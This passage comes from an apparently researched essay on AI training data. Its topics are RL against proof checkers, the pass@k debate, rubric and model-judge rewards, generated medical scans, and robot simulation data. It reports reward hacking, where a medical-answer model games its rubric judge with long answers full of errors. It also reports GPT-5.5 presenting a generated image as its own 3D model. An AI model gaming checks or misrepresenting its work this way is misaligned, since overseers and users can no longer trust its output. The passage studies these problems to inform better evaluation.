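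According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18. A Lean version of the proof was ready the next day.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much of this ability came from training against verifiers. Reinforcement learning probably contributed a great deal, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training problems, the share of computing power used for this stage, or whether Lean provided any of the rewards. For the August results, OpenAI used Lean to confirm the proofs after the model had found the arguments, which doesn't show how the model learned to find them.

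Checking proofs used to be a bottleneck. When OpenAI attempted the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge in February, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Lean can now establish that a formal proof is correct, although people still have to check that the formal theorem matches the one they care about. Lean also doesn't explain the proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of OpenAI's papers covers routine preparation at length but treats the main idea too briefly, and he adds that having a Lean proof gives him no understanding.

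Each checked proof can also become training data for the next model, even if no one understands it. That gives developers a growing supply of reliable mathematics, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it trains models on its own proofs.

### New abilities or sharper ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, human text still limits what a model can achieve, no matter how many answers a computer can check.

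The best-known evidence for such a limit comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

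1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test. It scores 1% with one attempt per problem but about 92% with 256. If, after training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, it scores 60% with any number of attempts. The trained model is far more useful, but the base model could solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version.

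Lucky guesses could explain some successes in mathematics, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to very hard problems. In one set of 25 such problems, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where an answer has to pass every test. The researchers also found that training on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

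Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach models new skills under certain conditions. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes work by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions f and g but held back combinations such as f(g(x)). For example, f might reverse a word and g might double its last letter. Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also finds that models can build new skills this way only if they already have the component skills.

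*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflict. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the limit of the model's ability. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, while many of the positive results come from invented tasks.

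Qu suggests that the answer depends on what the base model can already do:

| Can it do each step? | Does it ever produce a full solution? | What reinforcement learning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Make success more frequent |
| Yes | Rarely or never | Teach it to combine the steps, if some attempts succeed |
| No | No | Little, until other training supplies the missing steps |

Qu tested this on three small models. Some could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. They started learning after being given a modest number of worked examples combining the steps.

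Cai and colleagues used the same approach on competition mathematics. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, and showed it a teacher's solutions to a few of them before reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that developers can push past the limit that Yue and colleagues found, but the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do this alone, because the teacher's solutions added outside knowledge.

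*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. This is a large practical gain, but accuracy was averaged over eight attempts, and the original model might have solved many of the chains if given hundreds of attempts.

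Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find where the improvement appears in the model's writing, they let the base model write but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone recovered 35%.

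The trained model's choices mattered, even though there were few of them. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own first choices at the same places, after the same opening, the score was only 14.7%. The small number of choices therefore doesn't show that training added very little. A chess amateur who could ask a grandmaster for one move in 25 would also play much better, but that wouldn't mean the amateur already knew those moves.

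Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any solution. AlphaZero's untrained network could have played a brilliant game by chance, but training still gave it an ability it had lacked. For a forecaster, a skill that appears once in a million attempts is effectively absent unless a verifier can find that one success efficiently.

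The 2026 proofs don't settle the dispute. They were new to mathematics, but a model might reach a new theorem by combining known techniques unusually well. To test this, someone would need to give OpenAI's base model the same problems and a very large number of attempts.

### How the results fit Floridi's forecast

Chess and olympiad geometry fit Floridi's forecast well, because rules alone could generate the data. Mathematics and programming in general fit only part of it. The checks on answers follow exact rules, but the data are hybrid, because the models first learned from human text and people wrote many of the practice problems.

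The move from AlphaGo to AlphaZero also fits his expectation that developers would make their data as synthetic as possible. But general-purpose language models first trained on human text have since produced much of the most impressive mathematics by AI. From that text, the models learn to suggest plausible proofs to try. AlphaZero did not need human examples because even a player moving at random finishes games and wins some of them.

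A forecast based on whether rules can check the data would have predicted fast progress in mathematics and programming. But this forecast is adjusted with hindsight, and the secrecy about OpenAI's training makes it hard to know how much the checks contributed to that progress.

### A parallel forecast: the "Era of Experience"

David Silver and Richard Sutton also predict, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), that AI will increasingly generate its own data. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used up most of the best human data, or soon will, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries beyond human knowledge. They therefore think future systems should learn mainly by acting and observing what happens.

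One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, which they say began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. They accept human data as a starting point, so their forecast accommodates today's hybrid systems more easily than Floridi's does.

Silver and Sutton also don't require constitutive rules. In their view, a system needs a measurable result to serve as a reward and an environment that responds to its actions. For a health assistant, the reward might be based on a user's heart rate or hours of sleep. A system could also propose treatments for brain tumours, Floridi's hard case, and learn from the results without knowing the exact rules of tumour growth.

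But each result could take months, and a bad treatment would harm a patient, whereas AlphaZero's practice games took seconds and losing them harmed no one. Silver and Sutton's forecast therefore depends on how quickly, cheaply and safely AI can get results from the real world. Floridi's rules provide such results automatically.

The two forecasts also differ on which kind of data will grow. A patient's response to treatment is a record of the world, so it counts as historical data in Floridi's terms even if an AI chose the treatment. He expected developers to move away from such records wherever they could, while Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to collect far more of them. Mathematics can't show which forecast is better, because a proof checker is both a set of constitutive rules and an environment that responds. Laboratory chemistry would be a better test, since a chemist can run an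 experiment without knowing all the rules that determine its result.

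## Tasks whose results no rule can fully check

A chemist can settle a question by running an experiment, but in much professional work no such test exists, or its result comes too late. A biopsy may show whether a diagnosis was right, but often only after weeks and at some risk to the patient. When an appeal court overturns a ruling, the judges have disagreed, but that doesn't prove the first court was wrong. No experiment can establish that an essay is well written. For work like this, developers need examples and scores that rules can't produce.

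### Generated medical scans

Medicine is Floridi's example of a field whose rules nobody fully knows, so real records there should be hard to replace with generated data. A review in *JMIR AI*, led by Folguera-Profitós (2026), covers 160 studies in which researchers generated medical images from real ones. About three-quarters used GANs or similar designs. The review calls the images synthetic, but they are hybrid in Floridi's terms.

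Some of the studies tested segmentation, where a program outlines an organ or tumour. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area that the program and a radiologist both marked, divided by the sum of their two marked areas. If each marks 100 pixels and 80 of them coincide, the score is 160/200, or 0.8. Training on generated images alone lowered the score by a median of 10.2% compared with training on real ones, which would take a score of 0.80 down to about 0.72.

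Adding generated images to real ones helped a little. The median Dice score rose by 1.2%. For classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, median accuracy rose by 4.3% and recall (the share of true cases that the program finds) by 5.3%. These gains may be overstated, since the reviewers judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low risk of bias.

Generated scans can't show disease patterns that were missing from the originals. Suppose a GAN is trained on a hospital's 5,000 lung scans, none of which shows a certain rare tumour. If the generator happened to produce an image of the tumour, the discriminator would learn to rate it as fake, and training would push the generator to stop producing such images. Nobody could tell from the 5,000 scans whether the image showed a real disease or a mistake.

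A generator can still place a common tumour in a new position or in a patient with a different build, which probably explains why extra images help. A radiologist could also describe the missing tumour to the generator, or another hospital could supply examples. In Li and colleagues' terms, the new information from either source would open the training loop to an outside signal.

### Substitutes for a rule

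Where no rule can score an answer, developers mostly use human preferences, rubrics and model judges.

To collect preferences, they show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a number r, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, it predicts that about 73% of raters would prefer A. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly.

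This measures what raters like in the time they have, so it misses faults they don't notice. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an architecture project for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture was supposed to show the 3D model that GPT-5.5 had built, but it came from an image generator, and the actual model was crude and malformed. A rater who looked only at the picture would have rewarded the fake image. The reward model also adds its own errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work showing that training against a reward model for too long lowers the score given by a more trusted reward model.

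A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. If s is 1 for each criterion that an answer meets and 0 for the others, the score is

R = Σ w × s / Σ w

HealthBench is a test made up of 5,000 medical conversations, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each one. A rubric measures how fully an answer covers the points that the rubric's author thought of in advance.

High average scores can hide serious omissions. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion quotes Anthropic's results on a test of legal work, where Claude Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average but all of them in only 16.9% of tasks. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 21 criteria would meet them all about as often, since 0.92^21 is about 0.17. A contract that meets 20 of 21 criteria may be worthless if a court case depends on the missing clause.

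Work can also meet every criterion and still be bad. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) decided against detailed rubrics for judging freelance projects for this reason, especially in design.

Rubrics and preferences don't always favour the same model. On Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% on the rubric for a test of office work. But Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785 on the same test's Elo rating, which comes from comparing models' work head to head. On the usual Elo scale, a 15-point lead means Opus 5.5 would win only about 52% of comparisons.

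Because human experts are slow and expensive, developers often ask another language model to apply the rubric or pick the better answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several such judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On medical answers, the best open model agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria and the worst on only 62%. When the worst judge disagreed, it had nearly always given credit that the answer didn't deserve. Common mistakes were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion and accepting one because it was on the right topic.

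A model judge can also become less accurate as the work it judges improves. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until it accepted 3.3% of freelance projects by older AI systems, the same rate as people did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. According to the Center, the judge accepted too many projects because inspecting them properly requires opening the files in professional software, which AI systems are still bad at using.

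### How a partial check leads to reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when training raises a model's score on an imperfect check while making its work worse. Mahmoud and colleagues produced a clear example when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the better judges, scored the answers against rubrics.

Three stronger models then compared the trained version with the original. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale show what had changed:

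| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This was almost inevitable because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for each of nine facts and 10 points for making no false claims. A short, accurate answer with three of the facts scores 40, while an answer with all nine facts and a page of errors scores 90. Training depends only on the score, so it favours the second answer. The trained model's answers did become much longer, with more false claims.

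A more accurate judge can't fix this, because the judge may be applying the rubric correctly. Accuracy does matter for a different problem, undeserved credit. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of its newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

The evidence has weaknesses. The judges that worked without rubrics were also language models, and they may undervalue long answers. An automated process generated the training rubrics, and doctors might have written better ones. But the same pattern appeared on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and still gave 76% of the weight to criteria that reward including content.

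Developers can limit the damage. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to study when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out some criteria at random in each training step, which makes any single rubric harder to exploit. Stopping early also helps. In the run with GPT-4o-mini, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but a developer watching only GPT-4o-mini's own scores would have had no reason to stop. None of these methods makes a rubric as complete as a proof checker, because nobody can list every way medical advice can be bad.

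### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

Developers could partly avoid these imperfect scores if training on mathematics and code also made models better at everything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and another by fine-tuning it on a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems. Both copies then took four mathematics tests and four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage:

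| Model | Mathematics | Tests that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7% | 45.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| After fine-tuning on worked solutions | 49.8% | 21.1% |

So the training method mattered a great deal, even with the same problems. A survey of more than 20 other models in the same paper supports this. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved in other areas, but those trained by reinforcement learning usually did better than the rest.

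About 60% of the gain from 45.7% to 53.2% comes from one test of questions about a passage, on which the original model scored only 10%. A score that low suggests that the original model often failed to answer in the expected form, and training may mainly have corrected this. The score on following instructions rose by less than one point.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with a second model, Google's Gemma. Reinforcement learning on identical mathematics problems improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every other task.

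Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes how often a model chooses each strategy. In a simplified version of their theory, with one kind of training problem, the chance of using strategy z on a new task becomes

new chance ∝ old chance × (growth of z in training)^c

where c measures how similar the model finds the two tasks. Suppose a model applies a fixed formula 30% of the time and weighs competing considerations 70% of the time, both in mathematics and in law. Mathematics training raises the formula's share to 90%, which is a threefold increase, and cuts the other strategy to a seventh of its old share. If c is one half, the model will now apply a formula to 66% of legal questions. It gets worse at law if those questions need it to weigh considerations, even though it hasn't lost the ability to do so.

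The theory relies on a much simpler model than a real neural network, but some evidence supports it. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies Qwen used in a set of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question.

Other experiments had more encouraging results. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained only on logic puzzles after pretraining, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The share of very hard mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics also raised scores on general reasoning tests.

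But all these tests have answer keys. The experiments show that practice on one checkable task can improve performance on another, depending on the model and method, but they provide almost no evidence about whether such practice improves legal advice or prose. To test legal advice, researchers could train a model further on mathematics alone and ask lawyers to compare its advice with the original model's, without telling them which is which.

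### Open-ended office work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on work that has no answer key. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects, mostly past jobs by freelancers, including animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The jobs had taken people 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare an AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

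In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. A forecast of slow progress on all tasks that rules can't check would have been badly wrong about this work.

More time and better tools explain part of the increase. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first systems had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. But the jump from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2 came after those changes, so the models themselves probably improved a great deal.

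The index can't show which data made the AI systems better. Developers might have bought more examples from experts or used better rubrics, or practice at programming might have carried over. Many of the early failures were easy to detect by rule. In 2025, 18% of the systems' deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A computer can detect both faults, so training could have removed them without making the systems' designs any better. Poor quality, which affected 46%, is harder to score.

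Human verdicts are imperfect too. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable, but nearly all of it was bad, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Their 57% agreement when comparing two AI systems' work is a better sign of reliability, since chance would give 33%.

Comparing the index with similar tests suggests that the type of work matters as well as the lack of a rule. Brand and Burnham give the best scores as of February 2026:

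| Test | Type of work | Average time for a person | Who judges | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Human experts | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | A model with a rubric | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video and other media | 29 hours | Human experts | 4% |

Human experts judged both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but AI did far better at research and writing. This fits the idea that models do well where pretraining covers the work, since the web contains many reports but few complete records of how someone built a 3D model. But the Remote Labor Index projects were also much longer, and the tests used different software and scoring. Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index didn't fall as projects got longer, unlike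 success on the software tasks behind METR's time horizons.

Brand and Burnham add that all three tests give the AI a self-contained assignment. None includes a client who changes their mind halfway through, and the Remote Labor Index deliberately leaves out teamwork and tutoring. A high score therefore wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole job.

### Simple questions about pictures

A task with a definite answer can still be hard for AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They were also given sets of four versions of a question, with each version asked four times, and on average they got every answer right in 86% of the sets.

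Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. The categories that were difficult for people also differed from those that were difficult for models. On the first version of each question, people scored highest on vision (84%) and lowest on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%), while models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and procedures. The two groups answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

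When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its reliability score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. If a model has miscounted the objects in an image, further reasoning based on that count won't correct it.

A lack of suitable training data could explain this weakness. People seldom write down how many mugs are in a photograph or which key lies on top of another, so captions from the web would teach a model little about either. The model could equally be losing small details when it converts a picture into tokens. The exam can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in both data and design.

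The 73% also depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only those that at least one model got wrong, and 58% of the final set included a picture, often one that Gemini generated. The figure therefore doesn't describe errors in everyday use.

Visual skill on the exam also does not predict success at office work. GPT-6 Astra was more reliable than Claude Fable 5.2 on the vision questions (74% against 62%) but completed half as many Remote Labor Index projects. To find out how much labelled pictures matter, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different amounts of them and keep everything else the same.

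## The physical world: simulators, robots and driverless cars

Besides seeing well, a robot that clears a table has to know how far to turn each joint and how hard to grip a mug, and people almost never write such things down. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that language models could learn from a huge existing stock of text, but there is no comparable public stock of robot data. Developers have to record robot data, simulate it or generate it with a model.

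### The shortage of robot data

The traditional way to record robot data is teleoperation. A person steers a robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer stores the camera images and the position of every joint. A model then learns to predict the robot's next movement from the camera images. The recordings match the robot's abilities exactly, but each one requires a robot and an operator, and the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching. Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings prove useful.

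In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, published in *Science Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. By contrast, the largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which would take someone about 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

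Goldberg calculated that, at the rate data was then being collected, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. The rate soon rose. In November 2025, Generalist AI declared in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recordings and was adding over 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would still take about 1,700 years. By April 2026, the company had half a million hours, and it acknowledged that the model trained on them "does not solve all tasks".

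Developers can collect data faster by recording people instead of robots. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a million hours of recordings, a tenth of which NVIDIA released, in which people did tasks while sensors tracked their heads and hands. The recordings show where a hand went but not the forces that a particular robot's motors would need, so developers have to translate each movement for their own robot.

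Counting years also ignores coverage, because it treats every hour as equally useful. At an industry discussion reported in Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), Peng Pai, who develops world models for a Chinese robotics company, said that 100 kilometres on a nearly empty road might teach a model almost nothing, while a single plastic bag at a busy market crossing might reveal that its laser sensors and cameras give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. Caixin's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026) reports that many robot models still lacked enough varied training data in November 2026.

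Roboticists disagree about how much data alone can achieve. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a 2025 debate that Goldberg moderated. Russ Tedrake argued that robustness emerges with scale. His team's robot learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness, and began to recover from mistakes without anyone programming it to. Aude Billard replied that real-world data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly, so adding data without underlying structure produces brittle systems. Animesh Garg favoured combining learning with physical models.

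Goldberg also favours a combination. He wants companies to use conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for paid work, then train them on the data they record on the job. Ambi Robotics collected 22 years of data in four years this way, while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has an interest in this approach. Sorting packages covers only a small part of what a household robot would need to learn.

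### How a simulator generates data

A simulator stores the position, speed, shape and weight of every object in a scene. Many times a second, it uses the equations of motion to calculate how the robot's latest command affects them. It can then draw what the robot's camera would see and store that picture with the command, which gives the same kind of record as teleoperation.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, built such a system for a humanoid robot:

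1. Software turned smartphone pictures of a room into a 3D copy. This took about seven hours and cost $23, including seven objects for the robot to handle.
2. A person steered the simulated robot through each of three tasks 15 times.
3. Software moved the objects and the robot's starting point, then adjusted the recorded movements to fit.
4. The simulator ran each new movement. Between 25% and 34% of attempts succeeded, and the team kept only those.

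The 45 original demonstrations became 4,800. They are hybrid data in Floridi's terms because they depend on photographs and human movements.

The difference between a simulator and the real world is called the sim-to-real gap. Goldberg says that simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but is notoriously unreliable for robots that handle objects. Friction depends on microscopic features of a surface, and materials bend slightly when touched. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

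One way to narrow the gap is domain randomisation, which Josh Tobin and colleagues described in 2017. Developers vary the simulator's settings at random and train the robot to do well on average across all of them:

maximise E[success(robot, settings)]

Suppose a robot holds a 0.4 kg mug between two fingers. Each finger must press with at least (0.4 × 9.8) / (2μ) newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and mug. If the robot trains in a simulator that fixes μ at 0.5, the minimum is 3.9 newtons, and it might learn to press with 4.5. It would then drop a real mug with a μ of 0.4, which needs 4.9 newtons. If the simulator had varied μ between 0.3 and 0.7, the robot could have learned to press with 6.6 newtons, which is enough across that range. But that grip might crush a paper cup. A robot that can feel an object slipping could learn to adjust its grip instead.

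Randomising a simulator's physical parameters helps only if the range includes the real value and the simulator models the relevant effect. For example, varying the friction of a rigid mug doesn't teach a robot how to handle a cup that bends.

### Learned world models

A learned world model replaces hand-written equations with a neural network trained to predict video. It takes a picture and either an instruction or a series of robot commands, and generates the frames that might follow. The network learns from recorded footage, so its videos are hybrid data, although robotics papers call them "synthetic".

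Such videos look realistic but can be physically wrong. *Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated video in which the robot succeeds even though its gripper is in the wrong place. Video also lacks the robot's commands, so the researchers trained another network to infer them. They then ran the inferred commands in a conventional simulator and discarded those that failed.

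Robots trained only on videos that passed this filter succeeded in 55% of attempts on average, compared with 24% when half the training videos had failed it. The simulator can detect that a hand has closed on empty air, but it will miss a slip if it models friction incorrectly.

A world model can also help developers compare robot control models. *WoVR+ (2026)* tested two control models on three tasks and found a correlation of 0.97 between success in the world model and success on the real robot, though this rests on only six pairs of results. Further training on a mixture of 401 real and 480 generated recordings raised success from 71% to 91% when every attempt began the same way, but only from 73% to 77% when the starts were randomised.

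### Two comparisons of simulated, real and mixed data

Yang and colleagues tested their demonstrations on a real humanoid, which had to put a banana in a basket, place a hat on a cabinet, and carry a fruit basket to a stool, closing a cabinet door with its foot on the way. Each version made 60 attempts:

| Demonstrations for each task | Full tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 100 real | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated | 43.3% |
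| 800 simulated | 66.7% |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 53.3% |

With equal numbers of demonstrations, real and simulated data did about equally well. Simulation's advantage was that the team could make more demonstrations. Adding real data to the 800 simulated demonstrations seemed to hurt performance, but the difference of eight successes in 60 attempts could be due to chance.

A smaller test suggests why mixing real and simulated data might cause trouble. The team combined 25 real demonstrations from one part of a table with 25 simulated ones from another part, and the robot succeeded in six of ten attempts. When they replaced the simulated pictures with real ones but kept the simulated movements, it succeeded in all ten, so the pictures seem to have been the problem. This doesn't refute Goldberg's worry about physics, since a banana is much easier to hold than a full glass of water.

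When the team moved the robot's starting point or the objects, the robot succeeded 69% of the time after training on simulated data and 23% after training on real data. However, only the simulated demonstrations included those new arrangements. The result therefore shows how easily a simulator can add situations to the training data, but not that simulated data makes a robot better at handling situations it wasn't trained on. The control model had also been pretrained on other data, so the paper's claim to use no real robot data applies only to the training done for the paper.

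Jiang and colleagues compared the sources on seven simpler tasks for a robot arm, with 20 attempts at each. These are the averages for π0.5, the better of their two control models:

| Demonstrations for each task | Average success |
|---|---|
| 50 simulated | 8.6% |
| 50 real | 63.6% |
| 50 generated videos, filtered by a simulator | 55.0% |
| 5 real | 14.3% |
| 5 real and 50 generated | 65.7% |

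Five real demonstrations and 50 generated ones therefore did as well as 50 real ones. In unfamiliar surroundings, the model trained on real data fell to 16.4%, while one trained on generated videos reached 48.6%. The team had varied the backgrounds and lighting in those videos, so the gain again came from coverage. In a separate test on two tasks, adding more videos nearly stopped helping at about 150.

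Simulation alone was nearly useless in Jiang and colleagues' experiment but gave the best result in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Image quality probably explains much of the difference. Jiang's team used plain simulator images for that test, whereas Yang's team placed simulated objects in a photorealistic copy of the room. When Yang's team switched to plainer images, success on the banana task fell from seven of 20 attempts to three.

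Results from mixing also vary in other studies. In *RoboMIND 2.0 (2025)*, increasing the ratio of simulated to real demonstrations from 1:1 to 5:1 raised one model's success rate on a hard task from 50% to 70%, but another model failed at that task with every mixture. *DexTouch-WM (2026)* replaced half of the real data with output from a world model, and one control model's average score fell slightly, from 0.731 to 0.694. Developers evidently can't choose the best mixture without knowing the task, the control model and how realistic the generated data is.

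### Difficulty, complexity and enveloping

The other half of Floridi's 2019 article concerns AI in the physical world. It describes problems by the resources needed to solve them. Complexity is the amount of computation, in steps and memory. Difficulty is the amount of skill, especially physical skill. Floridi gives four examples:

| | Little skill | Much skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Little computation** | Turning on a light | Tying shoelaces |
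| **Much computation** | Washing dishes | Ironing shirts |

Machines handle complex tasks well but difficult ones badly, so Floridi predicts that successful AI will turn difficult tasks into complex ones. Chess, for example, is complex but easy, because anyone can learn to move the pieces in minutes, while football is simple but difficult.

Developers can do this by "enveloping", which means reshaping an environment to suit a machine's limited abilities. The word comes from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space it can work in. A dishwasher is a waterproof box built around a simple machine, and Amazon designs whole warehouses around its robots. Nike made a shoe that tightens itself with a motor and cable, which removes the need for a robot that ties laces. Floridi therefore expected machines like these to be the future, rather than androids that do chores the way people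 do.

The weak part of this scheme is its idea of difficulty. Floridi lists washing dishes among the tasks that need fine motor skills, then rates it as easy because even a philosopher can do it. But wet glasses and greasy plates would be very hard for a robot to handle, and how hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether machines can do it. If the scheme instead rated tasks by how hard they are for machines, washing dishes by hand would belong with ironing, and the dishwasher would be a better example of enveloping. The forecast would then need a way to measure that difficulty before anyone sees which tasks machines fail at.

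### Driverless cars

Floridi wrote that driverless cars would become a commodity once we could envelop their environment. He thought a driverless airport shuttle was plausible, but not a driverless version of the school bus in his village, whose driver has to cope with snow and no satellite signal.

By late 2026, driverless taxis were a substantial business. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, up 50% from a year earlier. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that its service is open to the public in 14 cities. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could hail a ride.

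The cars share ordinary streets with cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers, in cities that nobody rebuilt for them. Waymo also built its service with ordinary cars fitted with sensors, which kept the driver's seat that Floridi expected to disappear. If enveloping means changing the physical environment, he was wrong about what driverless taxis would need.

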